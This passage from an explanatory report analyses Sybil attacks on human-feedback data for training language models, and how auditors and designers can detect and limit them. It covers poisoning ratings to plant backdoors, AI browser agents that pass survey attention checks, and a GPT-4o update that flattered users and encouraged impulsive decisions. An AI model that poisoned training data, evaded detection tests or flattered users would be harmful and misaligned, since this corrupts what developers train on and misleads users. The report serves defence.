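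Suppose a company trains on a million ratings and accepts 10 from each user. The operator needs 10 accounts if 100 poisoned ratings are enough at any dataset size, but 1,000 accounts if the attack needs a 1% share, as in the experiment with 10,000 ratings. Hillel and colleagues did not test datasets anywhere near a million ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has confirmed that ratings from ordinary users can affect a deployed model. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

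According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Large numbers of people, acting independently, probably liked being agreed with, and training amplified that preference without anyone attacking the model. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and also mentioned changes to memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much of the shift came from the ratings. It also doesn't show that a small group could have caused the shift, because a preference shared by millions of users is a much stronger signal than a few hundred coordinated clicks.

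OpenAI's release of an overly flattering update shows how a company can miss such a change. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A false claim about one product would affect far fewer conversations and probably be harder to notice.

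In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If that means following the same users over time, it could also make new accounts less useful to a Sybil operator.

OpenAI's account covers one update at one company. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that leading AI companies train on users' conversations, but a company can train on the text of a conversation without using the ratings.

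### Cheap accounts, but more honest users

The table compares these channels with paid labelling on an open platform, using the earlier example of 40,000 comparisons.

| | Paid labelling | Arena votes | Feedback buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another account | Registration and often a good work record | Free, though a login may require an email address or social media profile | Free, or the price of a subscription |
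| Pay for each label | Yes | No | No |
| Checks | Gold questions, spot-checks, bans | Bot detection, rate limits, analysis of voting patterns | Seldom public |
| Who writes the prompt | Usually the developer, sometimes the annotator | The voter | The user |
| Labels equal to 1% of the total | 400 | About 50,000 on the text leaderboard | Unknown, because companies don't publish totals |
| Use in training | The purpose of the work | Possible, but no confirmed model | Confirmed by OpenAI for GPT-4o |

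At five minutes each, 400 paid labels take about 33 hours, and the developer pays for that time. Casting 50,000 votes on Arena would take more than 800 unpaid hours, even at one minute per vote. An operator would almost certainly have to automate the voting, which bot detection is meant to catch. Paid labelling may therefore be cheaper for someone who wants a fixed share of all the data, even though each account costs more.

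The comparison changes if the operator cares about a single obscure subject. A voter or chatbot user can raise that subject in every conversation, whereas on a typical labelling project the developer chooses the prompts and may never include it.

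## Finding linked accounts and limiting what they can do

An auditor can find linked accounts in a finished preference dataset only if someone recorded how the labels arrived. Before collecting data, a designer can choose what to record and organise the work to limit the damage an undetected operator can do. The calculations below use the earlier hypothetical dataset of 40,000 comparisons, with at most 100 labels per account.

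### Records an auditor needs

The auditor needs the comparisons and a file that ties each label to an account, device, payment destination and time. A single match between two accounts doesn't prove that they are linked, because each kind of match can have an innocent explanation. Operators can also avoid each kind of match.

| What two accounts share | Innocent explanation | How an operator avoids the match |
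|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses built on one pattern | A common way of forming addresses | Renting accounts that other people opened |
| IP address | A household, campus or office | A separate residential proxy for each account |
| Browser fingerprint or stored cookie | A shared computer | Separate browsers or rented machines |
| Payment destination | A couple with one bank account | Letting each account's owner collect the pay and pass on a share |
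| Working times that alternate and never overlap | Relatives who take turns at one computer | Paying helpers to work at the same time |

A browser fingerprint is an identifier that software computes from a browser's settings and other details. Wang and colleagues recommend fingerprinting because it can match two visits even in private mode, where cookies may be deleted. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*, which summarises guidance for health researchers, adds weaker signs, such as very quick replies to an advert and short e-mails in the same format from supposedly different people.

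Developers can compare IP addresses or bank details without keeping the raw values. A keyed hash always turns the same value into the same code, so an auditor can see that two accounts share a value without learning what it is.

### How surprising is a shared value?

Some shared values are so rare that coincidence is a poor explanation. If a share p of all people have a certain value, the chance that at least k of n unconnected people have it is:

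P(at least k) = 1 − Σ C(n, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed from x = 0 to k − 1

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x people from n. Wang and colleagues applied this binomial test to the passwords that Mechanical Turk accounts shared.

In one case, two of the 558 accounts had a password that makes up 5.75 of every million leaked passwords. The chance that both accounts in a given pair have this password is (5.75 × 10⁻⁶)², or about 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹. There are 558 × 557 ÷ 2 = 155,403 possible pairs, so the chance that at least one pair has it is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 195,000. The full formula gives the same result.

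Wang and colleagues report 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ for this case, which is more than eight times too low. For three accounts that shared another password, they report 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, but the formula gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. Their published chances therefore don't all follow from n = 558. The errors don't change the conclusion, because with the correct n each of the 31 groups still has a chance of about five in a million or less.

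The choice of p matters far more than these slips, since workers may not choose passwords the way the people in the leaks did. The test is convincing when no plausible error in p could explain the result. For 19 matches to be the expected number in the group of 19 accounts, the password would have to be about 27 times as common among these workers as in the leaks. For the group of 57, it would have to be about 26 million times as common.

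An auditor must also allow for the fact that searching through many values makes a coincidental match more likely. Wang and colleagues put the chance of such a match among the 181 people in their largest PIN group at 0.00016, but that is the chance that two or more people receive one particular PIN, such as 4071. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 possible PINs turns up more than once is about 80%, so a matching pair in that group is weak evidence that the accounts are linked. Three accounts with the same PIN would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that happening with any PIN is about 1%.

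An auditor comparing passwords can limit coincidental matches by ignoring common passwords. The expected number of coincidental matches is then at most the number of account pairs multiplied by the frequency of the most common password still counted. If the auditor keeps only passwords rarer than one in 100,000, that limit is 155,403 ÷ 100,000, or about 1.6 pairs. Wang and colleagues found 25 groups of accounts that shared passwords this rare.

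### Accounts that agree too often

If an operator leaves no shared password or device, the labels may still give the accounts away. Two independent annotators who are each right 75% of the time agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

On 100 shared comparisons, two independent annotators should agree about 62 or 63 times. The chance that they agree 85 or more times is only about 6.4 in ten million, but 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so chance alone would produce around 32 such pairs. An auditor who banned every account in those pairs could ban 64 honest people. Raising the threshold to 90 agreements cuts the expected number of falsely flagged pairs to about 0.02.

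Even this threshold is valid only if all comparisons are equally hard. If annotators are instead right 95% of the time on half the comparisons and 55% on the other half, their average is still 75%, but independent annotators now agree on 70.5% of comparisons. About 29,000 innocent pairs would agree at least 85 times. The auditor should therefore use everyone's labels to estimate how often annotators normally agree on each comparison, and give more weight to pairs that repeatedly share an unpopular choice.

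The test also works only if accounts have labelled the same comparisons, and many datasets have just one label per comparison. Buying three labels per comparison barely helps, because if 40,000 comparisons are assigned at random, two accounts with 100 labels each would share 100 × 100 ÷ 40,000 = 0.25 comparisons on average.

A designer can create overlap by giving every account the same set of comparisons. Twenty shared comparisons are too few for 400 accounts, since about seven pairs of unlinked accounts would agree on all twenty by chance. A perfect match on 40 would be very suspicious, but the set would take up 40% of each account's allowance. An operator who notices the same tasks on several accounts can also vary the answers to avoid a match.

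In a dataset with one label per comparison, an auditor can still use account records to identify a suspected group and then compare its labels with everyone else's. Suppose browser fingerprints connect 20 accounts, whose 2,000 labels include about 20 on vaccines under random assignment. If honest annotators choose the answer that casts doubt on vaccination 25% of the time, the group would be expected to choose it five times. The probability of it doing so 15 or more times by chance would be about one in 260,000. A count of 15 would therefore be evidence of steering as well as shared control, although a household with sincere shared opinions could produce the same pattern. The auditor should pick the topics before looking at the labels, or correct for the number of topics tested.

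### Why test questions miss a human operator

Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer, or instructions to tick a particular box, that identify people who click without reading. Like gold questions, they don't show whether several accounts belong to one person, so an operator who reads them can answer them correctly from every account.

Researchers still rely heavily on attention checks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect data from crowds, lists them among the most common precautions, at 61.3%. The project in *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three checks in each bundle of 30 posts and excluded the labels of anyone who failed two. That rule removes careless work, including from linked accounts, but it doesn't remove the labels of an attentive operator.

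Gold questions also miss people who lie about one subject and answer honestly elsewhere. In the earlier attack on vaccine questions, 134 labels reversed the majority. If trusted reviewers relabelled a random 5% of the whole dataset, they would check about seven of those labels. They would also disagree with about 500 honest labels, because honest annotators are wrong a quarter of the time, so the seven would not stand out. Relabelling all 400 vaccine comparisons would expose the shift and cost about $400 at $1 each, or more for expert reviewers. But the developer has to guess which subjects to check this way.

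Wang and colleagues suggest varying the questions, for example by asking one account the colour of a banana and another the colour of a cherry. This stops workers from sharing an answer key, but they can still answer correctly by reading each question.

Wang and colleagues also propose a test for repeat visitors, in which a participant searches for an unusual character in the same crowded display several times. A newcomer should gradually get faster, while someone who has practised under another name should be fast from the start. They did not try the test on linked accounts, and it would fail if the operator had a different helper take it for each account.

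### AI agents that pass the tests

An AI agent here is a language model connected to a browser that can read pages, click and type without human help. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one from OpenAI's o4-mini. The agent gave each invented respondent an age, income and education, kept track of earlier answers, and typed letter by letter with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. When instructed to type 17 if human or the first digits of pi if a language model, it typed 17 every time.

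*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that designers originally built these checks to catch inattentive people, so a program that reads every word passes them easily. Westwood's experiment measures what an agent can do, while other researchers have tried to find out how many agents are actually answering surveys.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026) reported on a study that Prolific funded. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, it correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggested that they came from simple scripts rather than modern agents. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in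 the result and had not let outsiders examine the detector.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their methods in more detail in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to respondents on seven online platforms. Five tests separated people from agents well: an analysis of typing patterns, questions that software answers better than most people, two kinds of instruction hidden in text that only software would read, and reCAPTCHA. The ordinary attention check was not one of the five.

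At least one of the five tests flagged 2.4% of in-person respondents, 6.0% of those on Prolific and 41.0% of those on a CloudResearch service that draws on Mechanical Turk. The last figure is much higher than Prolific's 16%, perhaps because the typing test can also flag people who paste in text. Neither study measured agents on preference-labelling projects.

The results suggest that keeping the tests secret helps. Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every fully automatic agent whose designer did not know them. An agent whose designer knew all the tests escaped the four it tried to evade, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid $1. That deters someone who works for the money, but an operator who wants influence might accept the loss of about $5,200 per 1,000 surveys.

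In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Three of the agents used free models on a local computer and cost only electricity once the equipment was in place. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Two commercial agents failed reCAPTCHA on every run, and two others were detectable because they tried to paste text. The free agents never pasted text and seldom failed reCAPTCHA, but they always followed an instruction hidden in one part of the page.

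Written answers distinguished these agents from 3,242 human respondents better than timing or ratings did. The difference was between group averages, so it doesn't show how reliably a developer could classify a single answer.

Preference labelling gives a detector less data, because the annotator may only click A or B. The labels may also look normal. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human annotators about as often as those annotators agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with the annotators less often. A developer could ask for a written reason on one comparison in ten. At a minute each, this would add about 67 hours of work to 40,000 comparisons.

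Pasting alone is weak evidence of a fully automatic agent. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Someone who pastes may be consulting a chatbot for one answer, which is a different problem from an operator running fifty agents.

### Design: assignment, caps and separate roles

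Since some linked accounts will escape detection, the designer should limit what they can do. Assigning tasks at random raises the number of accounts an attacker needs in the vaccine example from two to about 134. The drawback is that annotators can no longer choose subjects they understand, though a developer can still assign specialist tasks at random among qualified people.

Random assignment fails if annotators can skip as many tasks as they like. If one task in 100 is about vaccines, an operator could skip the other 99. If the developer allows only 20 skips for every 100 labels, an account sees at most 120 tasks for every 100 it labels, and only one or two of them are about vaccines. But a strict limit also pushes annotators to guess at questions they don't understand.

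A cap on labels works only if it applies to each verified person rather than each account. The developer can set it by deciding how large a poisoning rate to tolerate and how many accounts one operator might hold undetected:

cap = tolerated share × all labels ÷ undetected accounts

Suppose the developer assumes five undetected accounts and tolerates poisoning of 0.5% of the labels, the level at which Rando and Tramèr's reward model already favoured harmful answers to prompts with the trigger. The cap is then 0.5% × 40,000 ÷ 5 = 40 labels per account. The project would need at least 1,000 annotators instead of 400, so it would have to screen more people, and each would gain less experience.

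Having different people write the prompts and rank the answers makes backdoors harder to plant. As calculated earlier, it cuts the share of comparisons an operator fully controls from 5% to 0.25%. It does nothing to stop someone who only wants to favour a product when ranking answers to other people's prompts. It also works poorly for conversations, and the ranker may not know what the prompt's writer wanted.

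The developer can also use separate data for each stage of training. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that this can weaken an attack. Their attack poisoned both the example answers and the reward model's data, so it has less effect if the attacker can reach only one of them. They also found that trying to detect poisoned comparisons was ineffective, because the poisoned comparisons looked so much like honest ones.

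Splitting a poisoned dataset at random would not keep the poison out of either stage, because a dataset with 5% poison yields two halves with about 5% each. The developer should recruit different annotators for each stage, preferably through different collection channels. Each stage then has less data unless the developer buys more. Separation offers little protection if the operator promotes something the model already says often.

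### Design: combining labels when some are corrupt

A developer who pays several annotators to judge each comparison can require more than a simple majority. If a label needs four votes out of five, the honest votes favour it by at least two to one even when two of the votes for it came from linked accounts. With five honest annotators who are each right 75% of the time, about 65% of comparisons get a label, and 2.4% of those labels are wrong, compared with 10.4% under a simple majority. But the developer pays for five votes on every comparison and gets no label for about a third of them, mostly the difficult ones.

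The rule also lets an operator with two seats block the correct answer, which can never get four votes if both accounts always vote wrongly. The wrong answer gets four votes when at least two of the three honest annotators make a mistake, which happens 15.6% of the time. That is far below the 57.8% the operator would win under a simple majority, but every label that passes on those panels is wrong. Developers should therefore send split votes to trusted reviewers instead of discarding them. Weighting annotators by how often they agree, as the Dawid-Skene method does, has a different weakness because, as described earlier, linked accounts can raise one another's weights by agreeing.

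Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, apply a similar idea to a system that collects feedback during training, when an attacker can intercept some of the answers. The system asks for many judgements of the same two behaviours and averages them. If it collects 100 judgements and the attacker can change at most five, the average can move by at most five percentage points. The researchers' defence raises the estimated reward by an amount that depends on the attacker's power, so that the system keeps trying options the attacker wants it to abandon.

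The method provably withstands any attacker who stays within a known budget, and simulations support the proof. It requires extra exploration, which a company might notice as time spent on poor answers. The developer also has to know the attacker's budget. A cap on labels per person can help set one, but no fixed budget is safe if an operator can open unlimited accounts.

### What identity checks can establish

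Popular AI reports that the March 2026 privacy policy of Outlier, a large labelling platform, allows Scale to collect identity documents, selfies, facial measurements, device identifiers and activity records. Scale may keep the verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the service. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* reports that Persona, the company that checks identities, can also collect location, address and credit data.

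Matching a face to an identity document at sign-up can stop someone from using a stolen or invented identity, but it can't stop account rental, because the real owner passes the check and then hands over the password.

Repeated face checks make it harder to rent out accounts, since the owner must be available for every check. An operator with twenty rented accounts would need twenty owners on call, and they would probably want a larger share of the pay. A cooperative owner could still complete each check and return control to the operator. Unpredictable checks with short deadlines would be the hardest for operators to plan around, but they would also cause problems for honest workers with slow connections or poor cameras.

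Platforms could also compare faces across accounts. This would help find one person who opened several accounts, but not an operator who rented accounts from different people. As with comparing labels, checking many pairs produces false matches. If the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, each new applicant to a platform with 900,000 workers would have about 0.9 false matches on average, so a match should lead to human review rather than an automatic ban.

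On some Outlier projects, Scale may capture a worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes record video of it, according to an August 2026 notice summarised by Popular AI. Screenshots could reveal remote-control software or a chatbot in another window, but they also capture private messages and other people's information. Workers may refuse, but then can't do paid work on those projects.

### The complaints against Outlier

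On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints about these practices under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. Each complaint concerns an individual worker. Scale has no main office in the European Union, so no single regulator takes the lead.

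The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports three main allegations from the complaints. The first is that up to 19 trackers monitor people while they work, including by recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that they could turn the resulting file into a replay of a working session. The second allegation is that Outlier repeats invasive face and document checks without explaining why. The third is that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and none received an answer.

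Scale rejected the complaints the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". The company says in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* that it discloses its practices and that workers consent to them. It says it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. Workers switch on the screen-recording tool themselves. However, Popular AI notes that the notice for this tool cites Scale's "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, not consent. No regulator had ruled when Rijo wrote on 28 October.

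The dispute matters for detecting Sybil attacks because device records and typing patterns are among the best evidence of linked accounts. But much of the alleged tracking seems unnecessary for linking accounts. The complaints name trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and a platform can compare devices without sending data to any of them. A developer could also explain each check, restrict access to the records and delete them on a fixed date. It is harder to judge whether the face checks are proportionate, since a single check at sign-up does little against rented accounts.

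### Honest workers who fail the checks

A false alarm can cost a worker their income. Popular AI reports that, under Outlier's screen-monitoring rules, an automated flag can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. The reports on the complaints don't give the number of mistaken suspensions.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the risk depends on the platform. Their five tests flagged 12 of 200 people on Prolific and 41 of 100 on Mechanical Turk. At the 2.4% error rate they measured in person, about five of the 12 people flagged on Prolific would be honest, compared with only one or two of the 41 on Mechanical Turk. The real number of mistakes may be higher, because honest people working alone at home may paste text or look things up more often than people sitting near a research assistant.

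Linking accounts through shared IP addresses can get honest people banned because they share a connection or use a VPN for privacy. Many researchers already take strong action on uncertain evidence. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 38.6% of the researchers who had noticed answers written by a language model said they had blocked the workers.

A developer can avoid much of this harm by deciding separately whether to use the labels and whether to penalize the worker. Leaving 100 suspicious labels out of training costs about $100 if the developer still pays for them, a small loss even if the suspicion is wrong. Closing an account or refusing payment should require stronger evidence, such as several independent matches, and a person should review that evidence. Workers also need a way to appeal. An appeal can reveal some of the platform's methods to someone who really does run several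 accounts, but reviewers can describe the kind of evidence without giving the exact threshold.

### Checklist

For an auditor:

1. Obtain the account, device, payment and time records for every label, or record which of them are missing.
2. Look for rare shared values, and allow for the number of values searched.
3. Compare labels between accounts only where they overlap enough, using the normal agreement rate for each comparison.
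4. Treat suspected linked accounts as one annotator, then recalculate the largest share of the data that any one operator supplied, both overall and by topic.
5. Retrain without the suspected labels, if the budget allows, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

For a designer:

1. Assign tasks at random and limit skipping.
2. Cap labels per verified person, with a lower cap on sensitive topics.
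3. Use different people to write prompts, rank answers and supply data for each stage of training.
4. Change the detection tests regularly, and repeat identity checks at unpredictable times where account rental is likely.
5. Collect no more personal data than these checks need, and let a person review every ban.
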